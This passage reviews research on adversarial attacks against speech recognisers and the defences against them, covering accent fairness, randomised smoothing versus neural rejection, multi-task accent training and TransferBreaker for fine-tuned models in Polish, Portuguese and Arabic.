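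The attacked accuracies look low partly because the attacks are strong. The early version tested strengths of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two thirds of that range lies above 0.1. If the loudest possible sample is 1, as is usual, perturbations at strengths of 0.1 to 0.3 can be 5 to 15 times as large as the limit of 0.02 that Ziv and colleagues used for their universal attack. If a defence protects one accent better than another against faint perturbations, an average dominated by loud ones could fail to show the difference.

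The two collections also differ in vocabulary, microphones, number of speakers and mix of accents, any of which could affect the outcome. Leaving some speakers out of AudioMNIST's training data, then testing the same network on both the excluded and the included speakers, would come much closer to isolating the effect of an unknown user. This experiment would also require a form of adversarial training that leaves the network able to recognise digits.

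### Accents, ages and genders

The early version reports each group's results on Common Voice Clips for 16 networks. Four use wav2vec 2.0, with its pretrained encoder left unchanged and a small classifier trained on top. Richards and colleagues coded each defence as 1 if a network had it and 0 if not, and correlated these values with each group's AUC_acc. A positive correlation means networks with the defence tended to protect the group better.

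| Accent | Adversarial training | Pretraining (wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| US | −0.65 | 0.64 |
| England | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Irish | −0.45 | 0.67 |
| Canadian | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Australian | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Indian | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| African | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hong Kong | −0.69 | 0.59 |
| Singaporean | −0.16 | 0.36 |
| Philippine | 0.04 | 0.28 |

If the results are taken at face value, adversarial training made the models less secure for most accents. The correlations for gender and age look similar, at −0.55 for women, −0.61 for men and between −0.43 and −0.62 for every age group up to people in their sixties. People in their seventies are the exception, at 0.47, but they account for only about 1% of the recordings.

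The choice of networks explains much of this. None of the wav2vec networks had adversarial training, and they withstood the attacks far better than the others. The correlation therefore compares seven adversarially trained networks with nine others that include the four strongest. Among the networks without pretraining, the one that resisted attacks best was adversarially trained. Also, when one column is higher, the other tends to be lower. The groups that gained nothing from pretraining, Australians and people in their seventies, are among the few for which adversarial training did not look harmful.

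Pretraining had the clearest relation to equality between groups of speakers. Pretrained networks tended to show smaller differences between accents and, to a lesser extent, between genders, but larger differences between ages. A broad training set may help, although the wav2vec networks are also much larger than M5. With only 16 networks, the weaker correlations may be due to chance.

### Two ways to refuse a recording

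A voice-controlled machine can do harm by acting on the wrong command, so its makers may prefer it to do nothing when it is unsure of a command. Richards and colleagues imagine a factory robot that systematically refuses commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents because its defence misclassifies their speech as an attack. To test real defences, they compared neural rejection with randomised smoothing on Common Voice Clips.

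Neural rejection looks at where a recording falls among the training examples. The network turns the recording into an internal representation h, and a separate classifier, a support-vector machine, scores each word by how close h lies to training examples of it. The scores fall towards zero as h moves away from all of them. The system refuses the recording if the highest score is below a threshold t:

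refuse if max over words c of p(c | h) < t

Attacked recordings often fall far from the training data in a model's feature space, but recordings of an unfamiliar voice may too. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, criticises much earlier work for treating variation between groups as noise to be reduced. Neural rejection can go further and treat that variation as evidence of an attack.

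Randomised smoothing tests whether the network's answer stays the same under random noise. The system makes n copies of the recording, adds different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and has the network classify them all. It then uses a binomial test to check whether the top word's lead over the runner-up could easily be due to chance. The test's p-value is the probability of a lead at least that large if the two words were equally likely. If the p-value is above the threshold α, the system gives no answer; otherwise, it outputs the word with the most votes.

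With 10 copies and a vote of 7 to 3, the p-value is 0.34, so the system refuses to answer at an α of 0.05. With 100 copies and a vote of 70 to 30, the p-value is below 0.0001, so the system answers. The leading word gets 70% of the votes in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that the network outputs that word more often than the other.

### Why smoothing looked fairer

Richards and colleagues used a σ of 0.1 and 10 to 10,000 copies. They averaged refusals of clean recordings over thresholds from 0.001 to 1.

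| | Neural rejection | Smoothing, 10 copies | Smoothing, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate (AUC_FPR) | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| Largest difference, gender | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| Largest difference, age | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| Largest difference, accent | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.003 |

Smoothing was also more accurate than neural rejection, at 73.0% against 64.6%. With 1,000 or more copies, it had smaller differences between gender, age and accent groups than neural rejection did, and Richards and colleagues recommend it for that reason. With only 10 copies, it had larger differences than neural rejection for gender and age.

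Smoothing with many copies refused different groups at similar rates mainly because it refused almost nobody. When the average refusal rate is 0.001, the rates for two large groups can hardly differ by much. Relative to the average refusal rate, smoothing was less even across accents than neural rejection. Its largest accent difference was about 1.5 times the average with 10 copies and roughly 3 times with 10,000, compared with 0.8 times for neural rejection, though rounding makes the 10,000-copy figure imprecise.

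The averages measure different things in the two systems. Under smoothing, a recording's refusals averaged over all values of α come to roughly its p-value, which shrinks towards zero as the system adds copies. Under neural rejection, the average over t is 1 minus the classifier's highest score, so a figure of 0.337 means that the score averaged about 0.66, and adding copies would not change it. A fairer comparison would set both systems to refuse the same overall share of genuine speech, or to stop the same share of attacks, before comparing accents. The refusal experiment contains no attacks, so a system that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

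Richards and colleagues name older adults and women with Indian accents among the people a rejection system could shut out, but they give no refusal rates for individual accents. They report only how refusals relate to the amount of training data for each accent. Under smoothing, accents with more training recordings had fewer refusals (correlation −0.65). Under neural rejection the correlation was −0.04, which is surprising because that method depends on closeness to the training examples. The number of recordings may matter less than how varied they are, or how much an accent resembles the more common ones. By gender, the average refusal rates under neural rejection were 0.311 for women, 0.309 for men and 0.296 for others.

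Wrongful refusal is easy to measure on a much larger scale because the measurement requires no attack. *FairSSD* (Yadav, 2024) ran about 0.9 million genuine Common Voice recordings through synthetic-speech detectors to look for bias by gender, age and accent. The same recordings could be used to measure refusal rates for each accent, which are missing from the comparison of smoothing and neural rejection.

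### Equal answers and equal protection

Smoothing also gives a guarantee, and this can differ between speakers even if the system answers all of them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) states it as follows. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the network chooses the winning word under noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other word. No perturbation with an L2 length below

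R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can then change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

With a σ of 0.1, if the network identifies the right word in 90% of one speaker's noisy copies and a single wrong word in the other 10%, R is about 0.128. For a one-second recording, that is an average change of about 0.001 per sample. For a second speaker with a 60–40 split, R is only 0.025, a fifth as large. With 10,000 copies the system answers both speakers, but a much smaller perturbation is enough to exceed the second speaker's guarantee. Richards and colleagues measured refusals, so their results can't show whether these margins differ between accents.

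*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), the study they set out to extend, used this kind of radius to compare how far different groups' inputs are from being misclassified. Research on images suggests that smoothing can affect groups quite unevenly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied smoothing to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships. Adversarial training produced the same pattern.

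*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that accuracy became more uneven across image classes as the noise increased. At a σ of 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy in networks trained without noise. Uneven accuracy across classes need not mean uneven accuracy across groups of people, since a speech system can confuse two words equally often in every accent. Still, these results make it risky to conclude that smoothing is fair in general from one test in which it seldom refused anyone.

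### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of known and unknown users. Parekh states in *ACES* that adversarial training can worsen differences between demographic groups, but does not test an adversarially trained recogniser. For images, *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier evidence that larger perturbations in adversarial training make robustness more uneven across classes. This agrees with the early result that higher limits were associated with larger group differences on Common Voice Clips.

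*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), the nearest recent speech experiment, involves no attack. It compares ways of training a detector for the phrase that wakes a voice assistant. FilterAugment cut the performance difference between the sexes by 88% and between ages by 30%, but widened the difference between accents. Mixing frequency statistics between recordings narrowed the age and accent differences but widened the difference between the sexes. Hiding random frequency bands during training narrowed all three, perhaps because it stops the detector from relying on a band that suits one group of voices. As with pretraining in the earlier study, a method that makes a system fairer by accent may make it less fair by age or sex, so each has to be checked separately.

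*Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, by Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, provides better recordings for checking whether a defence works across groups of speakers. It contains 166 hours of voice-assistant requests from 1,038 speakers, with a controlled mix of gender, age and dialect. The dialects are all North American, so it can't replace Common Voice for Indian or Singaporean English. Meta AI's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* reports that geographic labels and self-identified ethnicity are poor indicators of accent, and recommends grouping voices automatically by how they sound. A defence could appear to work equally well across labels such as "African" but fail for a particular kind of voice within one of them.

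## Training a recogniser to identify accents as a defence

Adversarial training is slow because engineers must compute an attack on each recording before the model can learn from it. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, looked for a faster defence that needs no attacked recordings. They trained one network to transcribe speech and tell US accents from Indian ones at the same time. They hoped that features useful for both tasks would be harder to attack.

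Training a recogniser to identify accents as well as transcribe speech is a form of multi-task learning. Earlier studies, including *Joint Modeling of Accents and Acoustics for Multi-Accent Speech Recognition* (2018), combined the two tasks to improve accuracy. Das and Chau describe their study as the first to examine whether multi-task learning protects a recogniser from attack, and nobody seems to have repeated it in speech since.

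### One encoder, three outputs

Das and Chau fine-tuned a public recogniser on about 260,000 Common Voice recordings. Its encoder is a Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutions that pick up short-range patterns in the sound. The encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, which three parts called heads take as input. A CTC head and an attention decoder like Whisper's each transcribe the recording. The third head identifies the accent. It averages the vectors over the whole recording and passes the result through five layers to classify the accent as "US" or "Indian".

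Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

L = λ_A · [ λ_C · L_CTC + (1 − λ_C) · L_DEC ] + (1 − λ_A) · L_ACC

L_DEC is the decoder's loss, and L_ACC is the accent head's ordinary cross-entropy loss. λ_A sets the share of the total loss weight given to transcription, and λ_C sets how much of that share goes to the CTC head. With λ_A at 0.7 and λ_C at 0.5, the two transcription losses each have a weight of 0.35 and the accent loss has a weight of 0.30. Setting λ_A to 1 removes the accent task.

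After training, the CTC head and the decoder can score possible transcripts together, or the engineer can drop the CTC head and use the decoder alone. Either way, the encoder keeps what it learned from the CTC loss.

### Why a second task might make an attack harder

The idea comes from computer vision. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, consider an attacker who wants to fool every task at once. He has to follow the average of the tasks' gradients, and where these point in different directions they partly cancel. For small perturbations and two equally weighted tasks, their formula makes the average damage proportional to

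√( (1 + c) / 2 )

where c is the covariance of the two gradients divided by the variance of one. If the gradients are unrelated (c = 0), the damage falls to about 71% of what it would be for a single task. At c = 0.5 it falls only to 87%, and at c = 1 the second task is no help.

This argument doesn't cover the attack that matters here, in which the attacker wants a false transcript and doesn't care which accent the model reports. He can ignore the accent gradient, so the gradients no longer cancel. Mao and colleagues found in experiments that extra tasks also helped when the attacker targeted only one, but the formula doesn't explain why. Das and Chau rely on a looser idea, that attacks exploit fragile patterns in the data and that an encoder serving several tasks will learn sturdier ones.

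Earlier work on vision models had already given reason to doubt that training on extra tasks is a dependable defence. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) trained 935 models on different combinations of tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks helped against attacks with an L2 limit, but found that they didn't reliably help under an L∞ limit. With larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task equivalents when the attacker targeted one task. Das and Chau tested only an L2 limit, the more favourable case.

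### The attack and how they scored it

Das and Chau ran targeted PGD on about 1,000 test recordings. The target for each recording was the phrase of *lorem ipsum* placeholder text closest in length to its real transcript. The attacks ran for 500 to 2,000 steps with an L2 limit of 2.0. If the audio is on the same scale as in *ACES*, that limit is 200 times as large as Parekh's and corresponds to an SNR of roughly 14 dB for a typical five-second utterance. At that ratio, the perturbation has about a fifth of the speech's amplitude, and listeners would hear it.

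The score is the WER between the model's transcript and the attacker's phrase, so higher is better for the defender. Suppose a speaker says "open the front door" and the attacker wants "lorem ipsum dolor sit". The transcript "lorem ipsum front door" scores 50%. A correct transcript scores 100%, but so does "oh pen a fund", which is useless to the speaker. A high score therefore means that the attacker failed to get his phrase transcribed, not that the recogniser still worked. Das and Chau say that the ordinary WER followed equivalent trends, but they publish no figures for it under attack.

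### Dropping the CTC head

The table gives this score for the main combinations. Training used λ_C = 0.5 when it included the CTC head alongside the decoder, and λ_A = 0.7 when it included the accent head.

| Heads in training | Heads that transcribe | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 8.99% | 7.14% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35% | 72.31% | 57.57% | 49.79% |
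| CTC, decoder | CTC, decoder | 61.55% | 37.49% | 26.09% | 20.40% |
| CTC, decoder | Decoder | 99.95% | 81.29% | 68.45% | 63.29% |
| Decoder, accent | Decoder | 97.60% | 78.07% | 65.24% | 57.75% |
| CTC, decoder, accent | Decoder | 100.65% | 85.06% | 73.70% | 67.04% |

The CTC head was very easy to attack, and using it alongside the decoder to choose the transcript made the recogniser less robust. Das and Chau attribute this to CTC's tendency to put nearly all the probability on one symbol in a few frames, which lets an attacker produce overconfident scores that outweigh the decoder's. Training with the CTC head and then dropping it made the recogniser more robust. After 2,000 steps, the score was between 60% and 63% for the three CTC weights they tried, compared with 49.79% for a decoder trained alone.

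None of the models stopped the attack. Every score was still falling at 2,000 steps, when the best model scored 67.04%. Assuming its score fell evenly between measurements, the decoder trained alone reached that level after about 1,200 steps, so the defence made the attacker take roughly 1.7 times as many steps to get the same result.

### How much the accent task contributed

Das and Chau report that the three-head model gains 17.25 points over the decoder alone and 59.90 points over CTC alone. Most of the larger gain is the decoder's 42.65-point lead over CTC before any multi-task training.

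The split of the 17.25-point gain between CTC and the accent task depends on which is added first. Adding CTC to the decoder's training gains 13.50 points, and then adding the accent task gains 3.75. If the accent task is added first, it gains 7.96 points and CTC gains the other 9.29. CTC training, which does not involve accent, gains more in either order.

The effect of the accent task alone is each model's score with the task minus the matching model's score without it. All of these models transcribe using only the decoder.

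| CTC weight in training (λ_C) | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.25 | +5.76 | +7.67 | +7.96 |
| 0.3 | +0.22 | −2.53 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| 0.5 | +0.70 | +3.77 | +5.25 | +3.75 |
| 0.7 | +3.98 | +1.24 | +1.10 | +5.23 |

The accent task made the model harder to attack at most settings, but at a CTC weight of 0.3 it made the model easier to attack at three of the four lengths. These results for the accent task don't support the claim in the abstract of *Hear No Evil* that training on diverse tasks "consistently" makes attacks harder.

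In models without CTC, devoting 20%, 30% or 40% of training to accent helped at every attack length, while 10% hurt at every length and 50% gave mixed results. Das and Chau picked 30% for the three-head models because it had done well in that comparison. They don't mention using separate recordings to choose it, so the top row of the table may overstate the benefit of the accent task somewhat. They also give only one result per setting, with no repeat runs to show how much the score varies by chance.

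It isn't certain that the accent head learned much about accents either. It was about 90% accurate at choosing between two accents, but most of the test recordings may have been from US speakers. *Best of Both Worlds* (Das, Bodapati and colleagues, 2021) had used Common Voice recordings a year earlier, and 87% of its US and Indian recordings were from US speakers. If the test set had a similar mix, a program that always answered "US" would have scored about 87%. Shuffling the accent labels, as Parekh did, would show whether the benefit came from accent or just from training the encoder on a second task.

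### New speakers, new accents

*Hear No Evil* doesn't test an unseen accent, since US and Indian English were both in the training data. The test speakers were probably new, because Das and Chau used Common Voice's own training and test sets, which are meant to have no speakers in common. However, they don't discuss speakers or compare results for new and familiar ones.

They also give no results by accent, so the defence could have helped one group and harmed the other. With 87% of the recordings from US speakers, an average gain of 3.75 points would be consistent with a gain of 6 points for US speakers and a loss of about 11 for Indian speakers. Results by accent would have been useful because their score suits comparisons between accents better than ordinary WER does. Before an attack, the score is close to 100% for every speaker, however badly the recogniser handles their voice, so no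 accent starts at a disadvantage.

Some evidence from clean speech suggests that accent information can help a recogniser with accents missing from its training data. Prabhu and colleagues gave their recogniser a set of learned vectors for each training accent, and it improved on both familiar and new accents, but they did not test it against adversarial attacks.

### A better-informed attacker

Das and Chau's attacker computes gradients only through the heads that produce the transcript, and never tries to fool the accent head, which is reasonable given his goal. He also doesn't use the CTC head once the defender has dropped it, which is a more serious omission. An attacker with the encoder's parameters could train a new CTC head on it, then look for a perturbation that pushes both this head and the decoder towards his phrase. Because the CTC head is so easy to fool, its gradient might lead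 to an encoder output that the decoder's gradient alone would take much longer to find.

Results from computer vision make this defence worth trying. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that the more parameters two tasks share, the better an attack on one carries over to the other. On one set of indoor scenes, carry-over from attacks on segmentation (labelling every pixel) rose 23-fold as sharing increased. Their own attack balances the gradients so that no task dominates, and it beat simpler attacks on most of their models.

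Ghamizi and colleagues show that a defence of this kind can seem effective because the attack used to test it is weak. When they tuned the training weights of a model that estimates depth and segments images, the rise in depth error under ordinary PGD fell from 5.74 times the clean error to 1.25 times. Under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, the rise was 17.17 times with equal weights and 18.27 times with tuned ones, so tuning no longer gave any protection.

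Das and Chau also tuned weights and tested them only with fixed-step PGD, on one encoder. At the same 2022 conference, Olivier and Raj argued that the field should stop judging robustness from one or a few models. They also suspected that a decoder's depth hampers PGD without making the model safer. That concern applies to *Hear No Evil*, because all its good results depend on the decoder. More recent work, such as *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), instead uses multiple tasks to detect attacks.

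### Should a recogniser keep accent information or lose it?

A year before *Hear No Evil*, its lead author, Das, and colleagues trained a CTC recogniser's encoder to hide accent instead of identifying it, by subtracting the accent classifier's loss from the total instead of adding it. The recogniser learned from transcribed US speech and untranscribed speech in six other accents. They report that WER across all seven accents fell by 33%, from 19.92% to 13.28%. But retraining on the US speech alone reduced it to 13.42%, so hiding accent accounted for almost none of the improvement. In *Hear No Evil*, a model that learned to identify accents had a clean WER of 15.86%, compared with 16.62% for the decoder alone. These results give little reason to think that clean accuracy depends on whether the encoder is trained to identify accents or hide them.

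Parekh's finding that accent and speech-sound information overlap seems harder to reconcile with an accent task that helps, but both can hold. If an attacker can do damage by pushing on accent directions, an encoder that represents accent more strongly ought to be easier to attack. However, Parekh weakened those directions without retraining, while Das and Chau trained the encoder and all its heads together. Removing shared information can hurt transcription even if learning to represent it better helps. Both effects are also small. In Parekh's seven-accent round, weakening the directions raised average clean WER only from 32.7% to 33.0%.

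*Accent Recognition with Hybrid Phonetic Features* (2021) also suggests that recognising speech and recognising accents overlap. An accent classifier that also learned to transcribe did worse when trained on random transcripts than a version with no speech-recognition training, so correct information about speech sounds seems to help in identifying an accent. According to the paper, the two tasks can also conflict. Transcripts usually record the text that speakers were asked to read, so different pronunciations get the same label, and a model dominated by transcription may learn to ignore the differences between accents.

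Ordinary recognisers still retain some information about accent, though. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect accent deep inside both a CTC and a transducer model, and *AccentCL* (2026) builds an accent classifier on a frozen Whisper encoder. Das and Chau's accent head may therefore have added little to what the encoder already represented, which would fit the small and uneven gains. Attacking three otherwise identical models, one trained to identify accents, one to hide them and one on shuffled labels, would show whether accent has any part in the protection. Testing them on an accent left out of training would show whether the protection extends to new accents.

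## Adversarial training of fine-tuned recognisers in three languages

Engineers who accept the extra work of adversarial training, which Das and Chau avoided, must choose a model to compute the attacks on. The obvious choice is the model they are training, but a real attacker may only have access to a different one. The best choice therefore depends on whether attacks transfer between recognisers, and opinion on that has changed a lot since 2020.

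### From almost no transfer to near-total transfer

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on speech and speaker recognition and found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, though transfer was common in image recognition. Attacks on one speech recogniser failed on another even when they trained both with the same design, data, settings and initial random seed. A follow-up, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, examined each stage of a recogniser and identified six factors that prevent transfer, including recurrent networks.

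Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found that attacks transferred poorly between DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer encoder-decoder. A PGD attack computed on DeepSpeech 2 raised that model's WER from 10.9% to 46.4%, but an attack of the same size computed on the Transformer raised it only to 13.7%.

Self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled audio, makes speech recognisers more vulnerable to targeted attacks computed on other models. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed such attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and tried them on 12 other recognisers at 30 dB SNR. The eight with self-supervised pretraining got every word of the true transcript wrong, and six of them also output between 50% and 81% of the attacker's chosen words.

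To check whether pretraining was responsible, they trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without it. Attacks computed on pretrained models that were then trained on the full 960 hours of transcribed speech got at least 25% of the target's characters right on other pretrained models, but at most about 11% on models without pretraining. Two random sentences agree on 15% to 20% of their characters, so the attacks failed on the models without pretraining.

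The four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining produced less than 8% of the attacker's words, but they were still far from safe, with a WER between 63% and 91% against the true transcript. The early finding that attacks don't transfer therefore applies much better to targeted attacks than to untargeted ones, at least when the attacker optimises for 10,000 steps, as Olivier and colleagues did.

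Transfer is easier still when two models share parameters. Besides the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 models described earlier, Olivier and Raj tested a CTC model and an encoder-decoder that shared a recurrent encoder and had no self-supervised pretraining. The encoder-decoder had a WER of 121% on PGD examples computed on the CTC model. They warned that building private recognisers from public ones is dangerous, but research on this was slow to follow. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024) described transfer attacks on advanced models such as Whisper as unexplored, and Jin, Su and colleagues wrote in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) that most existing attacks still transferred poorly.

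### Attacking a private model through its public parent

Nafez and colleagues measured the risk to private models fine-tuned from four public ones: Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, MMS-1B and a large wav2vec 2.0 model that covers 53 languages. They fine-tuned each one separately on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave 12 private models. The attacker computes an untargeted perturbation for each recording on the public model and never queries the private one. At the 27 dB limit, a listener may notice a faint hiss in the pauses, but the attacked speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility.

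On average, the attack raised the private models' WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. For Whisper medium in Polish, WER rose from 9.6% to 86.7%. The attacker computed the perturbations on the public version of that model, whose WER rose from 15.3% to 118.1%, so fine-tuning removed only a small part of the harm.

Whisper and the CTC models fail differently. Whisper may repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching. Someone reading only such a transcript could not tell that it was wrong. The CTC models tend to drop words, substitute them or break them into fragments.

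Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Clean WER kept improving as the training data grew, but WER under attack fell by only 4 or 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours and stayed near 82%. They don't say whether the test speakers also appeared in training, but many probably did, since members of a parliament speak often. If so, training on a speaker's voice gave an undefended model little protection.

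### Which attacks to train on

Standard adversarial training computes attacks on the private model as it learns. Because the attacker here has only the public model, Nafez and colleagues compute attacks on that model instead and keep its parameters fixed. They call this Base-AFT, for base adversarial fine-tuning.

A first-order approximation shows why this is an easier task. Let gᵢ be the private model's gradient for the i-th number in the recording, and δᵢ the change the attacker makes to that number. The change in the private model's loss is then roughly

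Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ

An attacker with the private model can set every δᵢ to ε · sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker with only the public model has to use the signs of that model's gradient bᵢ instead, which raises the loss by ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(bᵢ). Standard adversarial training is meant to reduce the first sum, while Base-AFT needs to reduce only the second.

For example, a recording might consist of two numbers. The private model's gradient is 3 for both, and the public model's gradient is positive for the first and negative for the second. An attack computed on the public model changes the private model's loss by 3ε − 3ε = 0, so Base-AFT has nothing to correct. An attacker with the private model's gradient can still raise the loss by 6ε.

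This also exposes the weakness of Base-AFT, which is that it may leave the model open to attacks from any other source. Nafez and colleagues therefore add a second kind of training attack, HybridGrad, that mixes the gradients of both models. In each of its ten steps, the direction is

(1 − w) · (public model's gradient) + w · (private model's gradient)

after scaling the two gradients to the same size. The weight w rises evenly from 0.05 in the first step to 0.5 in the last. The resulting perturbation tends to work on both models, as a perturbation must if it is to transfer.

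The last part is a penalty on the encoder's output. Let h_b(x) be the fixed public model's internal representation of the clean recording, and h_t(x + δ) the private model's representation of the attacked one. The penalty is the average squared difference between them. The full defence, TransferBreaker, minimises

L(f_t(x), y) + λ₁ · L(f_t(x + δ), y) + λ₂ · (1/d) · ‖ h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²

Here f_t is the private model, L is its usual loss, y is the correct transcript, d is the number of values in the representation, λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 2.5. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean speech, the second trains it on attacked speech, and the third limits how far an attack can move the representation. Each batch uses either a public-model attack or a mixed-gradient one, chosen at random. The training attacks, at 22 dB SNR, are louder than the test attacks, at 27 dB.

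Nafez and colleagues call the penalty Latent Jacobian Regularization because a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes how small changes in the audio move the representation, though training never computes the Jacobian itself. The penalty worked better with the public model's representation as the reference than with the private model's own. For Polish Whisper medium, attacked WER was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% with the private model's own clean representation as the reference and 24.2% with the public model's. Using the public model as the reference might matter for accents, because it ties the private model to the public model's representation of a voice, even if that representation is poor. Nobody seems to have tested this.

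### Protection and its cost

The table shows WER before and after an attack computed on the public model, averaged over the four models.

| Language | Fine-tuning only | Standard adversarial training | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 10.1% → 81.3% | 13.4% → 34.7% | 12.8% → 21.8% |
| Portuguese | 14.8% → 91.8% | 18.4% → 41.2% | 17.0% → 24.2% |
| Arabic | 24.3% → 104.6% | 29.0% → 52.6% | 26.9% → 37.6% |
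| All three | 16.4% → 92.6% | 20.3% → 42.8% | 18.9% → 27.8% |

After TransferBreaker training, the attack raised WER by 7 to 11 points in each language, compared with 21 to 24 after standard adversarial training and more than 70 after ordinary fine-tuning. Arabic had the highest WER under attack mainly because it had the highest clean WER.

Attacked WER also varied less between models under TransferBreaker than under standard adversarial training. With TransferBreaker, averages ranged from 26.0% for Whisper large-v3-turbo to 31.4% for wav2vec 2.0, compared with 38.0% for MMS-1B to 48.4% for Whisper medium with standard adversarial training. Doubling the length of standard adversarial training lowered attacked WER for Polish Whisper medium only from 44.0% to 41.5%, so too little training doesn't explain the poor result.

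TransferBreaker is less accurate on clean speech than fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning alone reduced average WER from the public models' 24.5% to 16.4%, an improvement of 8.1 points. TransferBreaker kept 5.6 points of that improvement and standard adversarial training kept 4.2. TransferBreaker had a lower clean WER than standard adversarial training in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Polish on Whisper large-v3-turbo, where TransferBreaker had a WER of 11.8% and standard adversarial training 10.8%.

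TransferBreaker may reduce accuracy less in practice, because real audio is seldom clean. On Polish speech compressed as on a mobile phone call, Whisper medium had a WER of 15.6% with TransferBreaker and 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. With background chatter, the two WERs were nearly equal, at 13.2% and 12.9%.

Training takes much longer, though. On one graphics card, each pass through the 30 hours of Polish speech took Whisper medium 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues say they did not repeat runs because of the computation required, so there are no error bars. The gap between 42.8% and 27.8% appears across every model and language and is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a point or two in a single combination could be due to chance.

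### When the attacker knows the defence

So far, the attacker has known nothing about the defence. A better-informed attacker could apply TransferBreaker to the same public model, using their own recordings, and compute attacks on the resulting model, called a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues tested this in Polish and Portuguese, training the surrogates on audiobooks from Multilingual LibriSpeech.

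The next table shows what each part of the defence contributes for Polish Whisper medium. The last column gives the results of a white-box attack on the private model itself.

| Training | Clean | Public-model attack | Surrogate attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Base-AFT | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
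| Base-AFT, penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% | – |
| Base-AFT, HybridGrad | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% | – |
| TransferBreaker (all three) | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Base-AFT with the penalty is the best defence against the uninformed attacker and also has a lower clean WER than TransferBreaker. HybridGrad makes the model more vulnerable to the uninformed attacker but lowers WER under the surrogate attack by about 12 points. Even so, the informed attacker raises the WER of TransferBreaker's Polish Whisper medium to 44.1%, almost the same as the WER under the uninformed attacker with standard adversarial training.

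TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training nearly disappears against an informed attacker. Nafez and colleagues tested three models in two languages. Across these six combinations, average WER under the public-model attack was 37.6% with standard adversarial training and 24.0% with TransferBreaker. Under the surrogate attack, the averages were 45.0% and 43.1%. The runs were not repeated, so this 1.9-point difference is weak evidence that TransferBreaker is better. In every white-box test on Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0, the two defences were within 0.6 points of each other.

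Nafez and colleagues also gave one attacker the defender's training recordings, so the attacker's surrogate model differed from the private model only in random choices made during training. This makes it possible to separate the value of knowing the method from the value of having the data.

| What the attacker has | Polish, Whisper medium | Polish, wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper medium | Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 |
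|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defence method, own audiobook data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defence method, defender's data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Private model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Training a surrogate with the defender's method gained the attacker 16 to 23 points. Training it on the defender's own recordings instead of audiobooks added only about 4.5 more in each case. The two sets of recordings have largely different speakers, and different microphones and reading styles, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the defender's voices to train the surrogate, though he still computes a new perturbation for each recording he attacks.

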